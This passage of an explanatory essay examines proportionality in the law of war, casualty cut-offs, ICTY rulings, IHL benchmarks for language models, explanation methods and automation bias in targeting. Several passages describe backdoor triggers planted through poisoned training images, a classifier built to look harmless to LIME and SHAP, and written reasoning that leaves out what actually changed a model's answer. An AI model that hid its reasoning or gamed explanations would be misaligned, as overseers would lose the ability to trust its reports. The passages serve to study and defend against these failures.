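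The cut-off therefore determines who has to approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. A strike with one expected casualty is below the cut-off, but it would probably be excessive if the lorry were empty and abandoned. The strike with three is above the cut-off, but it might be lawful if the lorry held the last shells for a battery that was firing on a town. The Joint Chiefs warn that the method can reflect policy stricter than the law, and that it should not be read as evidence of what customary law requires.

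Schmitt and Thurnher proposed that people set a limit in advance and let a machine apply it, and Arkin's governor suppresses any shot above the limit. In American practice, by contrast, a human commander still had to judge a strike below the limit, and a more senior commander could approve one above it.

The manual is not entirely clear about where that judgement takes place. In its overview, the fifth question is both whether the harm would be excessive and whether to refer the decision upwards. The chapter on casualty estimates includes only the referral. This makes sense as a division of labour, since analysts aren't supposed to decide what is excessive. But a tired staff could easily come to treat a "low" estimate as meaning that the harm is not excessive, even though none of them had considered whether it was.

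American forces used numerical cut-offs in Iraq and Syria during the campaign against Islamic State. The Pentagon removed them from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily, and officials and advocates have since discussed whether to bring them back or use a non-numerical gauge. With or without a cut-off, the commander has to weigh the estimate against the aims of the operation, the risk to friendly forces and the value of the target, and the manual has no tables for these factors as it does for blast and population density.

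### One strike and two verdicts

This example assumes that all three casualties of the daytime strike on the lorry would be deaths. The lorry is carrying shells to a battery that is firing on soldiers as they cross a river. Without the shells the battery will stop firing, and staff officers expect this to save four of those soldiers. Two commanders accept every figure in the file.

One way to write down the choice they face is to call the strike excessive if

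*H* > *w* × *A*

where *H* is the number of civilians expected to die, *A* is the number of soldiers the strike should save, and *w* is how much a soldier's life counts beside a civilian's. The first commander thinks that all lives count equally, so she sets *w* at 1. The advantage is then worth up to four civilian deaths, and three is not excessive. The second thinks that soldiers are there to bear risks that the people in the tea house never took on, so he sets *w* at 0.5. The advantage is worth two civilian deaths, and three is excessive.

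The two commanders disagree about what armies owe to their own soldiers and to strangers. Neither is careless or callous, and thoughtful people hold both views.

The verdict changes when *w* is 0.75. Suppose the army buys a faster computer, which simulates the blast a million times and estimates *H* at 3.02 and *A* at 3.97. The verdict now changes when *w* is about 0.76. The extra computing makes this threshold more precise, but it can't determine which of the two commanders is right.

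It can still be very useful. If nobody reasonable would set *w* below 0.5 or above 1, both commanders would approve this strike if they expected it to kill one civilian and refuse it if they expected it to kill five. They could disagree only if the expected number was more than two and no more than four. Better estimates would show more reliably which strikes are open to such disagreement, so that commanders could spend their time on those. But people would still have to choose the range of weights, just as they would a single weight.

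The formula also makes the numerical approach look easier than it is. Staff can at least try to count the soldiers an attack would save. They would have to convert other advantages into lives, such as holding a ridge, misleading the enemy about the next attack or wearing down a regiment's supplies, and the officers would probably disagree about that too. The legal test is also stricter than a plain "greater than". A lawyer might say that harm is excessive only when it clearly outweighs the advantage, and somebody would then have to choose a number for "clearly".

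Engineers could try to avoid choosing a weight by training a model on thousands of past strikes to find the *w* that best fits commanders' decisions. That *w* would only describe what those commanders did. If they valued civilians too little, the model would reproduce that error, and its users might mistake the average of past decisions for a legal standard.

### What international judges have said

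In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks. The prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, asked a committee whether she should investigate the bombing. Discussing environmental damage in its 2000 report, the committee wrote that proportionality is "more easily stated than applied in practice". It made the same point about civilian deaths, where the comparison is often between "unlike quantities and values".

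It thought the extremes were easy. An army may not bomb a refugee camp because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, and it may bomb an ammunition dump although a farmer is ploughing nearby. For the cases in between, it listed four questions that the principle leaves open:

- what relative values to give to military advantage and to civilian harm
- what to include in the totals
- over what time and area to measure them
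- how far commanders must expose their own forces to danger in order to spare civilians.

The two commanders disagree on the last question. The committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would assign the same values to military advantage and civilian harm, or that commanders from different armies would always agree in close cases. It suggested relying on the judgement of a "reasonable military commander", and expected that in many cases such commanders would agree that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

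The committee did use numbers to assess the campaign as a whole. NATO flew 10,484 strike sorties and killed about 500 civilians, or roughly one for every 21 sorties. The committee saw no sign in those totals that the campaign was meant to cause heavy civilian casualties. But an average can't show whether a particular strike was excessive, and a single attack on a convoy near Djakovica caused 70 to 75 of the deaths.

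A fixed limit on expected civilian deaths per strike does not cap the total over many strikes. In the Kupreškić case, the tribunal's trial judges suggested that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might together break the law, even if no single one clearly did. The committee was sceptical that a series of lawful attacks could add up to a crime. Suppose a drone's limit is one expected civilian death per lorry, and it destroys 200 lorries in a month. It could kill about 200 civilians without exceeding that limit. Whether that is a legal problem depends on what period and area the attacker has to consider, which was the committee's third question.

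Trial judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) stated a test for proportionality in their judgement of 5 December 2003 against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general. According to the ICTY's digest, they asked whether someone in the attacker's position, who was "reasonably well-informed" and used what they knew sensibly, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The ICRC reproduces the judgement in its casebook.

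This test settles whose viewpoint counts and what they should have known. A commander who ignored a camera feed showing a full tea house would fail it. But the test can't define "excessive", because it uses the word itself. Both commanders at the river are reasonably well informed and have the same information.

#### The 200-metre rule

In the later trial of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general whose artillery had shelled four towns in the Krajina region in 1995, the judges did adopt a number. They assumed that any shell that landed within 200 metres of a legitimate target had been aimed at it. According to the ICTY's *Judgement Summary*, they treated every shell that landed further away as evidence of an unlawful attack. They sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison.

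The appeals judges unanimously rejected the rule in 2012. Voudouri's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač* reproduces their reasons. No evidence at trial had pointed to a 200-metre margin. One witness put one type of gun's error at 70 to 75 metres, and another suggested 400 metres for Croatian artillery. A third explained that error depends on wind and air temperature and grows with distance. The trial judges had rejected the 400-metre figure partly because it didn't explicitly allow for such factors, but their own figure didn't allow for them either.

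Gotovina's lawyers argued that with a margin of 400 metres, only 13 of the identified impacts would fall outside the permitted zone. A majority of the appeals judges found reasonable doubt about whether the shelling was unlawful, because there was no dependable margin and the gunners might have been firing at moving army vehicles. They acquitted Gotovina and his co-defendant.

This case supports only a narrow warning about numbers in the law of war, though people sometimes read it more broadly. The 200-metre rule concerned whether gunners had aimed at military targets, which is a matter of distinction. The trial judges dealt with proportionality separately, when they found that shelling aimed at the Krajina Serb leader Milan Martić was disproportionate. A gun's accuracy is also a matter of fact, so with firing tables and weather records the judges might have found a figure that survived the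 appeal, but no test firing could produce a figure for *w*.

The officer who sets the drone's threshold at 0.90 is in a more difficult position. If a court asked why she chose that number, she would need test results for similar lorries on similar roads and a reason for accepting the remaining errors.

### How far experts agree

The committee only guessed that lawyers and commanders would disagree. In 2020, *Unreliable protection*, by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, reported an experiment that tested the guess. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, where Sulitzeanu-Kenan does research, the participants included 289 academic experts on the law and moral philosophy of war from eleven countries and 234 military officers. The officers came from two countries, and laypeople also took part.

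The participants faced dilemmas about how many civilians an attacker may kill as a side effect of striking a legitimate military target. The researchers assessed how close the experts' answers were to each other (*convergence*), whether answers changed when a relevant factor changed (*sensitivity*), and how well participants resisted biases (*robustness*).

*Unreliable Protection* reports that the experts and officers did well on sensitivity and the laypeople did not. Convergence was poor. In a follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, three members of the team describe "wide disagreement between experts" about what the principle means in practice. They think this casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give useful guidance.

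People can be sensitive to the right factors and still disagree enormously about how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Three experts, for example, might be asked how many they would accept to destroy an ammunition lorry, and how many to destroy the battery it supplies. The first might accept one for the lorry and three for the battery, the second five and fifteen, and the third twenty and sixty. All three agree that the battery matters three times as much as the lorry, but the third would accept twenty times as many deaths as the first for either target.

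The experiment alone can't show whether this kind of disagreement means that people judge badly or that no single answer is right. But if the experts were simply confused, they would probably have overlooked relevant factors, and on the whole they didn't. Their answers look more like those of people who weigh the same considerations differently, as the two commanders did.

Disagreement among experts doesn't make every answer acceptable. Anyone who would bomb the camp to stop the knitting is mistaken, whatever other people think. There is probably an uncomfortably wide range of defensible answers, with clearly wrong ones on either side. Researchers could learn more by giving the same experts the same cases a month later, and then letting them argue. Anyone whose answers varied widely between the two rounds would be judging badly. If the answers were stable and the experts still disagreed after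 hearing each other's reasons, the dispute would seem to be about values.

The follow-up article suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which gives the character of the person acting priority over rules or totals. This fits the evidence in one respect, because a commander can take civilian lives seriously without knowing a correct number. But the approach would not much help the people in the tea house if two equally conscientious commanders would make opposite decisions about them.

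The experts' disagreement is the best argument for fixing a number. If officers differ as much as the experts did, a village's safety depends partly on who is on duty. An army that had all its officers and drones use the same weight would at least protect similar villages similarly, and the public could argue about the weight if the army disclosed it. The Joint Chiefs also want every command to apply their estimation method in the same way. The risk is that a bad weight would affect every strike, not just those of one bad officer. An army could fix a weight by issuing an order, without using an intelligent machine.

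### Tests of language models

Researchers have begun to test whether language models, programs that learn to write answers from huge amounts of text, can handle these legal questions. Unlike the drone's classifier, these models work from a written description. If the description includes the shells in the lorry and the twelve people in the tea house, the model doesn't have to detect them. The tests therefore measure a model's judgement much more than its ability to make the estimate.

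*WARBENCH* (March 2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios and scored how well their decisions complied with IHL. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92.0%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5%. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from Alibaba, scored 79.0%, and Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, scored 31.0%.

If the compliance score is the share of scenarios that a model handled lawfully, the top two models differ by about five scenarios, too few to show which is better. The small model's low score may matter more in practice, because a drone whose radio link is jammed can use only software that fits on board. But Meta released that model in 2024, and a newer one of the same size might do much better. Developers have also released stronger large models since March 2026, so the top scores may understate what current models can do.

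Disproportionate force was the most common violation in *WARBENCH*, at 38% of the total, followed by attacks on protected sites at 27% and indiscriminate attacks on civilians at 19%. The advanced models avoided most of the grosser errors but still sometimes misjudged proportionality when several tactical aims competed. One would expect models to struggle with proportionality, but its scoring is also the most open to dispute. A decision to bomb a hospital full of patients is easy to mark wrong, but the strike on the lorry can be marked wrong only if someone has already chosen a value for *w*.

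*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) handles this more cautiously. It uses two measures to assess language models that select targets in simulated conflicts. The first is how often a model strikes purely civilian targets, and any rate above zero counts as an apparent breach of distinction. The second is how often it strikes targets with both military and civilian uses, such as infrastructure that serves an army and a town. A high rate on the second measure shows that the model often chooses attacks that need a careful proportionality assessment. It doesn't show whether the attacks would pass one, so it doesn't count as a breach.

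A test in human rights law, a related but separate body of law from IHL, suggests that language models' results depend heavily on the task. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) used realistic scenarios annotated by human rights lawyers and other professionals. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.339 to 0.577 across the models, and accuracy on individual tasks ranged from 0.025 to 0.774. Lawyers often divide legal reasoning into issue, rule, application and conclusion, but this benchmark replaces the conclusion with a step in which the model proposes remedies. Its scores therefore can't be compared directly with those in *WARBENCH*.

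#### What agreement with experts would prove

If a model's verdicts matched those of a panel of experts in every case, that would be evidence that the model could identify the considerations the experts use and apply them to new facts, but not that the experts' verdicts were right.

The score would depend on how testers treated the experts' disagreements. Suppose ten officers consider the strike on the lorry and six approve it. A model that also approves it gets full marks if the answer key records only the majority view. If testers compare it with each officer separately, it agrees with 60% of them, and no model that gives a single verdict could do better on that case. Reporting only the first score would hide that four trained officers thought the strike unlawful.

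When ten officers with different backgrounds independently reach the same verdict, their agreement is some evidence that the verdict is sound. Ten drones running the same model will agree because they share that model. They would far outperform the experts by the standard of convergence, but their agreement would not show that the verdict was right.

Tests of sensitivity and robustness are more informative, because testers don't need to know the right verdict to run them. They can double the number of people in the tea house and change nothing else. If the model becomes *more* likely to recommend a strike, it has made a mistake, whatever value one places on the people inside. Testers can also change a detail that should make no difference, such as the name of the country.

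*WARBENCH* found something of this kind. No model refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although some models refused scenarios set elsewhere with matching violence and humanitarian dilemmas. This is a good reason to check whether the models value lives differently by region, but it isn't proof that they do, because a refusal may come from a developer's safety filter and have little to do with legal judgement. Engineers could probably train such inconsistencies away, and the improved model could then pass every such test with *w* set at 1 or at 0.5.

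## Whether explanations are true, and what they cost in accuracy and secrecy

A language model that approves the strike on the lorry will also generate a fluent explanation when asked. The drone's classifier outputs only a score, so engineers have to construct an explanation for it. Either explanation may misdescribe what the software computed. Christie and colleagues argue that providing explanations would also make an army's weapons less accurate and leak its secrets. The severity of each problem depends on how people produce the explanation.

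### How engineers produce an explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes models that people can read from black boxes that someone explains afterwards. One of her readable models predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for anyone who matches one of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences, and no arrest for everyone else. The model needs no separate explanation because these rules are the whole computation.

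Short rules like these don't work on pixels. For images, Rudin describes *prototype networks*. During training, such a network picks out parts of the pictures that are typical of each class, such as the head of a blue jay. It then measures how closely parts of a new picture resemble these prototypes, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the lorry's cover is 0.9 similar to a typical army cover, with a weight of 2, and its cab is 0.5 similar to a typical army cab, with a weight of 1. The total is 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3, which gives a score of 0.91. An engineer can see from the sum that the cover contributed most.

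Another readable design is the *concept bottleneck model*. It scores concepts that people have named, such as "canvas cover" or "mounted gun", and then computes its answer from those scores alone.

Other methods leave the black box as it is and study it afterwards. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the score. A common way to draw one is to calculate, for each pixel, how much the score would change if the pixel were slightly brighter.

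#### LIME on a picture of the lorry

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which imitates a black box with a much simpler model that only has to be right near one particular input. For the picture of the lorry, it works like this:

1. The software divides the picture into patches of similar pixels. Suppose there are only three: the canvas cover, the dirt track and the wheels.
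2. It makes copies of the picture with different patches greyed out, and runs each copy through the drone's classifier.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Here the weight halves with each patch that it greys out.
4. It finds the simple additive formula that best fits the scores, taking the weights into account.

With invented scores, the results might be:

| Patches left visible | Weight | Score |
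|---|---|---|
| Canvas, track, wheels | 1 | 0.91 |
| Canvas, track | 1/2 | 0.85 |
| Canvas, wheels | 1/2 | 0.49 |
| Track, wheels | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| Canvas | 1/4 | 0.43 |
| Track | 1/4 | 0.34 |
| Wheels | 1/4 | 0.16 |
| None | 1/8 | 0.10 |

The best-fitting formula is

*s* ≈ 0.02 + 0.45*c* + 0.36*t* + 0.06*w*

where *c*, *t* and *w* are 1 if the canvas, track or wheels are visible and 0 if they are grey. In this small example, the figure of 0.45 for the canvas is just the weighted average score with the canvas visible (0.75) minus the weighted average without it (0.30). The formula gives 0.89 for the whole picture, close to the classifier's 0.91. The explanation is therefore that the drone flagged the lorry mainly because of its canvas, and almost as much because of the track.

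Real pictures have many more patches. Forty patches would allow about a trillion copies, so LIME uses a random sample of them and keeps only the most important patches in its formula. Ribeiro and colleagues kept ten. In 2016 they needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction by a large image network. That is far too slow for an operator with a lorry on her screen, but fast enough for testers or investigators.

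#### SHAP, counterfactuals and looking inside

A related method, SHAP, averages the effect of revealing a patch over every possible order of revealing the patches. It uses the same eight scores and gives 0.42 to the canvas, 0.33 to the track and 0.06 to the wheels. These add up to 0.81, the difference between the scores for the whole picture and the blank one.

A *counterfactual* explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the decision. If the threshold for flagging is 0.90, and the wheels are the smallest patch that would lower the lorry's score below it when hidden, to 0.85, the explanation is that the drone would not have flagged the lorry if its wheels had been hidden.

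Engineers can also look inside a network for patterns of activity among its units that correspond to concepts people recognise. If one pattern appears whenever the picture contains dirt, they can suppress that pattern and see whether the score falls.

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers or when asked afterwards. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read. But the same opaque computation produces both the text and the answer, so the text isn't a record of that computation.

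### Whether the explanations are true

The methods give different results even with only three patches. Greying out the canvas lowers the score by 0.51, while LIME gives the canvas 0.45 and SHAP gives it 0.42. All three figures are correct. They differ because the canvas matters more when the track is visible than when it isn't, and each method averages over those situations differently. The counterfactual is also true, but it mentions only the wheels, which contributed least. An officer who read it would probably conclude that the drone recognises lorries by their wheels.

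Rudin argues that every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box perfectly, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and nobody knows which cases those are. This is a good argument against a simple model meant to imitate a complicated one everywhere, but it is less convincing against narrow statements about a single picture. The statement "Greying out the canvas lowered the score from 0.91 to 0.40" can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the network.

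More worryingly, Rudin argues that an imitation can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Journalists at ProPublica fitted their own model to the scores from COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. They found that their model depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. Similarly, if most lorries with army canvas are on dirt tracks, a model that imitates the drone's past flags might use the track even if the network ignores it. Changing the track while keeping the canvas the same tests whether the network itself uses the track, so experiments on the network are better evidence than correlations in its past behaviour.

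#### Tests of saliency maps, LIME and SHAP

Saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, the map explaining why a photograph of a husky might show a husky looked essentially the same as the map explaining why it might show a flute. Anyone who saw only the first map would have found it reassuring. The drone's testers should therefore ask for the map for "civilian" as well as the one for "military".

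In a stricter test in 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and redrew its saliency maps. A map that shows what the network has learned ought to change completely. The maps from some popular methods changed very little, though other methods passed. Rudin notes that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and a lorry has the same edges whatever the network has learned.

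In an early test of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained readable classifiers on reviews of books and DVDs, so they knew which words each classifier used. They then explained the predictions as though the classifiers were black boxes, and LIME recovered more than 90% of the words that mattered. This is encouraging, but the test works only on models that people can already read, because nobody has a list of correct answers to check the explanations of a deep network against.

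In the same experiment, the simple technique of removing one feature at a time did much worse on decision trees, because changing a single feature often had no effect on a tree's prediction. Suppose the drone flags any lorry that has either army canvas or camouflage paint. If a lorry has both, the drone will keep flagging it until both are covered at once, so an engineer who covers them separately will conclude that neither matters.

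LIME also has limits that its inventors acknowledged. Greying out patches can't explain a response to something that affects the whole picture, such as the yellow light at dusk. If the network behaves irregularly among very similar pictures, there may be no simple formula that fits, although engineers can measure how bad the fit is. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found several sources of uncertainty in LIME's results. One is the random sample, since two runs on the same lorry can use different copies and produce different formulas.

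A dishonest developer can exploit the altered copies of data that LIME and SHAP produce. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built a classifier that discriminated on real data but not on these copies, so the explanations looked harmless. A contractor could try the same trick to get a bad drone through its legal review. Reviewers can make this harder by also testing with real photographs that differ in one respect, such as the same lorry on tarmac and on dirt.

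#### Tests of internal analysis and written reasoning

People can misread what they find inside the network, even though looking there seems more direct. Meng and colleagues (2022) studied where a language model stores facts. They added noise to its internal activity until it could no longer answer a question, then restored the original activity one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. They concluded that the model stores facts mainly in particular components of its middle layers, and that engineers who want to change a fact should edit those components. A year later, Hase and colleagues disputed the advice about editing, and other researchers have since found that factual information is usually spread through the model. The experiment identified places where restoring the activity could bring back an answer, but it didn't show that the information was only there.

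Suppose engineers find a pattern of activity in the drone's network that seems to represent dirt. If suppressing it lowers the score on dirt tracks but doesn't change it on paved roads, they have good evidence that the network uses the pattern. But the network may also respond to dirt in other ways they haven't found, and that is much harder to rule out.

Testers can check a language model's written reasoning by adding a hint to the prompt and seeing whether the reasoning includes it. For example, they might ask twice whether a lorry is military, and the second time add that a senior officer thinks it is. If the answer changes from "civilian" to "military" but the reasoning covers only canvas and axles, it has left out what changed the answer. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the reasoning may include planted hints and still omit influences that nobody thought to test.

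Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned that changes in how developers train models could make the models' written reasoning less informative to the people monitoring them.

*Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), a study of people using video-recognition software, warns that explanations which misdescribe a model can cause mistrust and worse performance. Christie and colleagues' definition doesn't require explanations to be accurate, so an army that wanted to rely on them would have to add a condition. For example, it could require engineers to change the supposed cause and confirm that the output changes as predicted. Engineers could meet that requirement for the drone's dependence on canvas or dirt, but rarely for a language model's page of legal reasoning about whether three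 deaths at a tea house would be excessive.

### Accuracy on tables, signals and images

People often draw the trade-off between accuracy and explainability as a sloping graph, with deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the other. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used such a graph in 2016 to launch a programme on explainable AI. Rudin points out that the graph was not based on data and that its axes had no units. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, slides from his time managing the programme, Matt Turek labels a similar graph "notional".

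Rudin claims that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have an obvious meaning, such as age or number of convictions. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the competing algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. On records from a Florida county, the three-rule model of re-arrest did about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. COMPAS isn't a machine-learning model, however, so this comparison is limited evidence about deep learning. Rudin notes that people could probably understand COMPAS if its owners published it.

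She also has a theory about why readable models so often do well. A limited amount of data usually allows many different models to be almost equally accurate, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple enough to read. She calls this only a suspicion about what happens in practice, and even if a readable model exists, it may be very hard to find.

Some military data is structured. A munition that homes in on radars can work with a few measured quantities, such as signal frequency and the time between pulses. Decision-support software may combine a vehicle's speed, its route and the number of vehicles travelling with it. Anyone who wants to use a black box for such tasks should have to show that a readable model performs worse. An army could also use a neural network to find a lorry in an image and readable rules for every later step, which would keep the opaque part of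 the system as small as possible.

#### The evidence from images

Camera images are harder because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in accuracy with images. She reports that engineers had trained prototype networks to be "approximately as accurate" as the black boxes they started from, though the prototype networks were harder to train. Her main example is identifying birds, where experts explain their conclusions by pointing to a head or a wing.

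Prototype networks are also harder to interpret than they look. The network learns its own measure of similarity, so it may rate two covers as similar because both are muddy. An engineer who sees the lorry's cover beside a prototype army cover will assume that the network matched them because of the canvas.

DARPA's explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021, with eleven teams working on the techniques. It sought more explainable models that kept a high level of accuracy, according to the Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022). Gunning, Vorm and colleagues write in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021), a retrospective by people who ran and evaluated the programme, that it began by assuming an inherent tension between performance and explainability, but that they then found evidence that explainability can improve performance. They suggest this is because training a system to produce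 explanations gives it additional guidance about what to learn. The improvement may not occur in every case, they add, and no single method of explanation suits everyone.

The clearest figures come from a technique called Guided Zoom, developed at Berkeley. A network makes its first guess about a picture. An algorithm originally designed for explanations then finds the parts of the picture behind that guess and compares them with the evidence for the same class in the training pictures. If the network was looking in the wrong place, the system can change its answer. Turek gives these results:

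| Pictures of | Ordinary network | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

The gains are small but consistent, and telling similar aircraft apart is fairly close to what a weapon has to do. The network inside Guided Zoom is still a black box, so these gains show that explanation methods can add accuracy, but not that readable networks are as accurate as opaque ones. All these comparisons used networks from before 2021, and a readable design that matched those might still be less accurate than the much larger networks engineers train now.

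#### Accuracy on which pictures?

A more basic problem is that the official accuracy of a black box can be badly wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages in online newsgroups were about Christianity or atheism. They then trained a second one after removing many features that would not be useful elsewhere, such as details from the message headers. They tested both on the original kind of message and on websites about the same subjects:

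| Classifier | Newsgroup messages | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by the first column would have picked the worse classifier for the websites, where it did little better than chance. Most non-experts who saw explanations of individual predictions picked the better one. In another experiment, people with no training in machine learning read explanations and marked irrelevant words for deletion. After about eleven minutes of this, the retrained classifier was much more accurate on the websites.

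The same researchers deliberately trained an image classifier on twenty photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue when they saw only the classifier's predictions, and 25 did after they saw the explanations. Relying on snow to identify wolves is the same kind of fault as relying on dirt to identify army lorries.

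These results refute Christie and colleagues' premise that explanations bring only a conceptual benefit. Their other premise, that a black box is sometimes the most accurate option, still holds for camera images and other raw signals that engineers can't reduce to a few meaningful measurements. But someone has to show that this is true for each weapon, using images from places like those where the army will fight.

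Rudin makes two proposals that would put this burden on the developer. The stricter one would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Under either proposal, an army could still use a black-box drone that wrongly flags 1% of civilian lorries when the best readable system flags 3%, but it could not claim that advantage without checking how accurate readable systems are.

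Christie and colleagues seem to cite Rudin for the view that explanations of deep learning are at best plausible stories. Rudin is very critical of such explanations, but she concludes that people should avoid black boxes in high-stakes decisions, while Christie and colleagues use the same criticism to argue for allowing them.

### What explanations give away

Some explanations reveal a great deal about the software. Take the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

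*z* = *b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*x*<sub>*n*</sub>

An outsider who can submit pictures and read the scores needs *n* + 1 well-chosen pictures to find the classifier's *n* + 1 unknown numbers. For a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, that is 10,001 pictures. If the software also returns an exact saliency map, which shows how much *z* changes with each pixel, she needs only one picture, because the map is the list of weights and the score lets her work out the one remaining number.

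A deep network isn't a single formula of this kind, but many networks behave like one when a picture changes very slightly, so each exact map reveals a little of how the network works. Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that outsiders can use such explanations to reconstruct some models with far fewer queries than they would need with outputs alone.

A summary like "mostly the canvas, then the track" wouldn't let anyone copy the network, but it could be more useful to an enemy than the exact map, because an enemy could learn from it what to repaint. An army therefore has to protect both the detailed maps, which rivals could use to steal its software, and the plain summaries, which enemies could use to fool it.

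#### Capture and probing

Christie and colleagues suggest that an army can avoid such leaks by never producing the explanations. This doesn't help if enemy engineers recover the software from a crashed drone, because they can do the analysis themselves. Encryption might stop them from reading the software, but the army could encrypt the explanations too.

The enemy may instead have to learn by watching. He could send decoy lorries down the road under different covers and see which ones the drone attacks. From each trip he would learn only whether the drone attacked, which may have depended on the light or the drone's position. Trying ten covers five times each would take fifty trips and lose him many lorries. A leaked summary would spare him these trials, so secrecy has value in this situation. It is most valuable for software that stays in a headquarters or on a warship, and least valuable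 for cheap drones that regularly crash behind enemy lines.

Rudin doubts that hiding a model is generally a good way to stop people from gaming it. If a credit score measures the right things, a borrower who learns how it works can raise it only by becoming a better borrower. This argument needs some changes before it applies to war, because a driver who swaps army canvas for a farm tarpaulin is still driving an army lorry. But it gives engineers a reason to prefer features that are hard to fake. How low a lorry sits under a load of shells is harder for an enemy to change than its cover, which he can replace in minutes.

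#### Applying Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs's principle works for ciphers because the key is small, separate from the machine, and replaceable within minutes if the enemy steals it. A classifier has no separate key, because its secrets are in the same weights it uses to recognise lorries. To replace them, engineers would have to retrain and retest the network, and lawyers might have to review it again. Even then, a new network trained on the same pictures would probably respond to the same canvas.

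An army therefore cannot apply the principle literally to the drone, but can use it as a planning assumption. Testers would assess the drone as though the enemy already had a copy. To surprise the enemy, commanders would rely on things they can change quickly, such as the patrol route, the time of day and which other sensor has to confirm a target. If the drone is useful only while nobody knows about the canvas, it may stop being useful after the first crash.

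An army that does no analysis may also miss a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes the classifier fail whenever it appears. Someone who can tamper with the training pictures may be able to plant one. For example, a small coloured patch on a lorry's door might make the drone ignore the lorry, even though the drone passes every ordinary test. Turek reports work at Carnegie Mellon University in which people using an explanation tool detected such backdoors better than the automated detectors available in September 2020. The researchers also found that an attacker doesn't need the exact trigger, so enemies who didn't plant the backdoor could use it too.

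Explanations can therefore still help an enemy. But not producing them protects an army only if the enemy can't capture the system or test it freely, and if nobody has already tampered with it. The army can't confidently rule out tampering unless somebody examines the network.

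## Over-reliance on AI in military decisions

An army that can't explain its drone's classifier can still have a person check each target. Christie and colleagues rely on this check when they call for a human in or on the loop wherever an autonomous weapon would otherwise pose a significant risk to compliance with international humanitarian law. The check protects civilians only if the person sometimes overrules the machine, and does so mostly when the machine is wrong.

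*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of mistake it causes. An operator makes an error of commission when she acts on a wrong recommendation, for instance by confirming a strike on a farmer's lorry. She makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for instance by overlooking a bus that the software didn't mark. The opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice despite having good reason to think it better than one's own judgement.

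### Why operators stop checking

Checking a flag takes time and attention. An operator with other work to do will tend to check only when

*q* × *V* > *c*

where *q* is how likely she thinks it is that the machine is wrong, *V* is how much catching a mistake matters to her, and *c* is the effort of checking. Nobody does this sum at a screen, but it helps to sort out the causes of over-reliance, because each of them lowers *q* or *V* or raises *c*.

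A long run of correct flags lowers *q*. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Enthusiasm for AI can lower *q* even without a record of correct flags. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports that researchers who showed people real and synthetic faces found that AI guidance may be more likely to mislead those with a positive view of AI.

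Time pressure and a high volume of flags raise *c*. Suppose a proper check of one lorry takes five minutes. An operator who gets ten flags in an eight-hour shift needs 50 minutes to check them, but one who gets 300 would need 25 hours. She will have to approve most of them at a glance, however conscientious she is.

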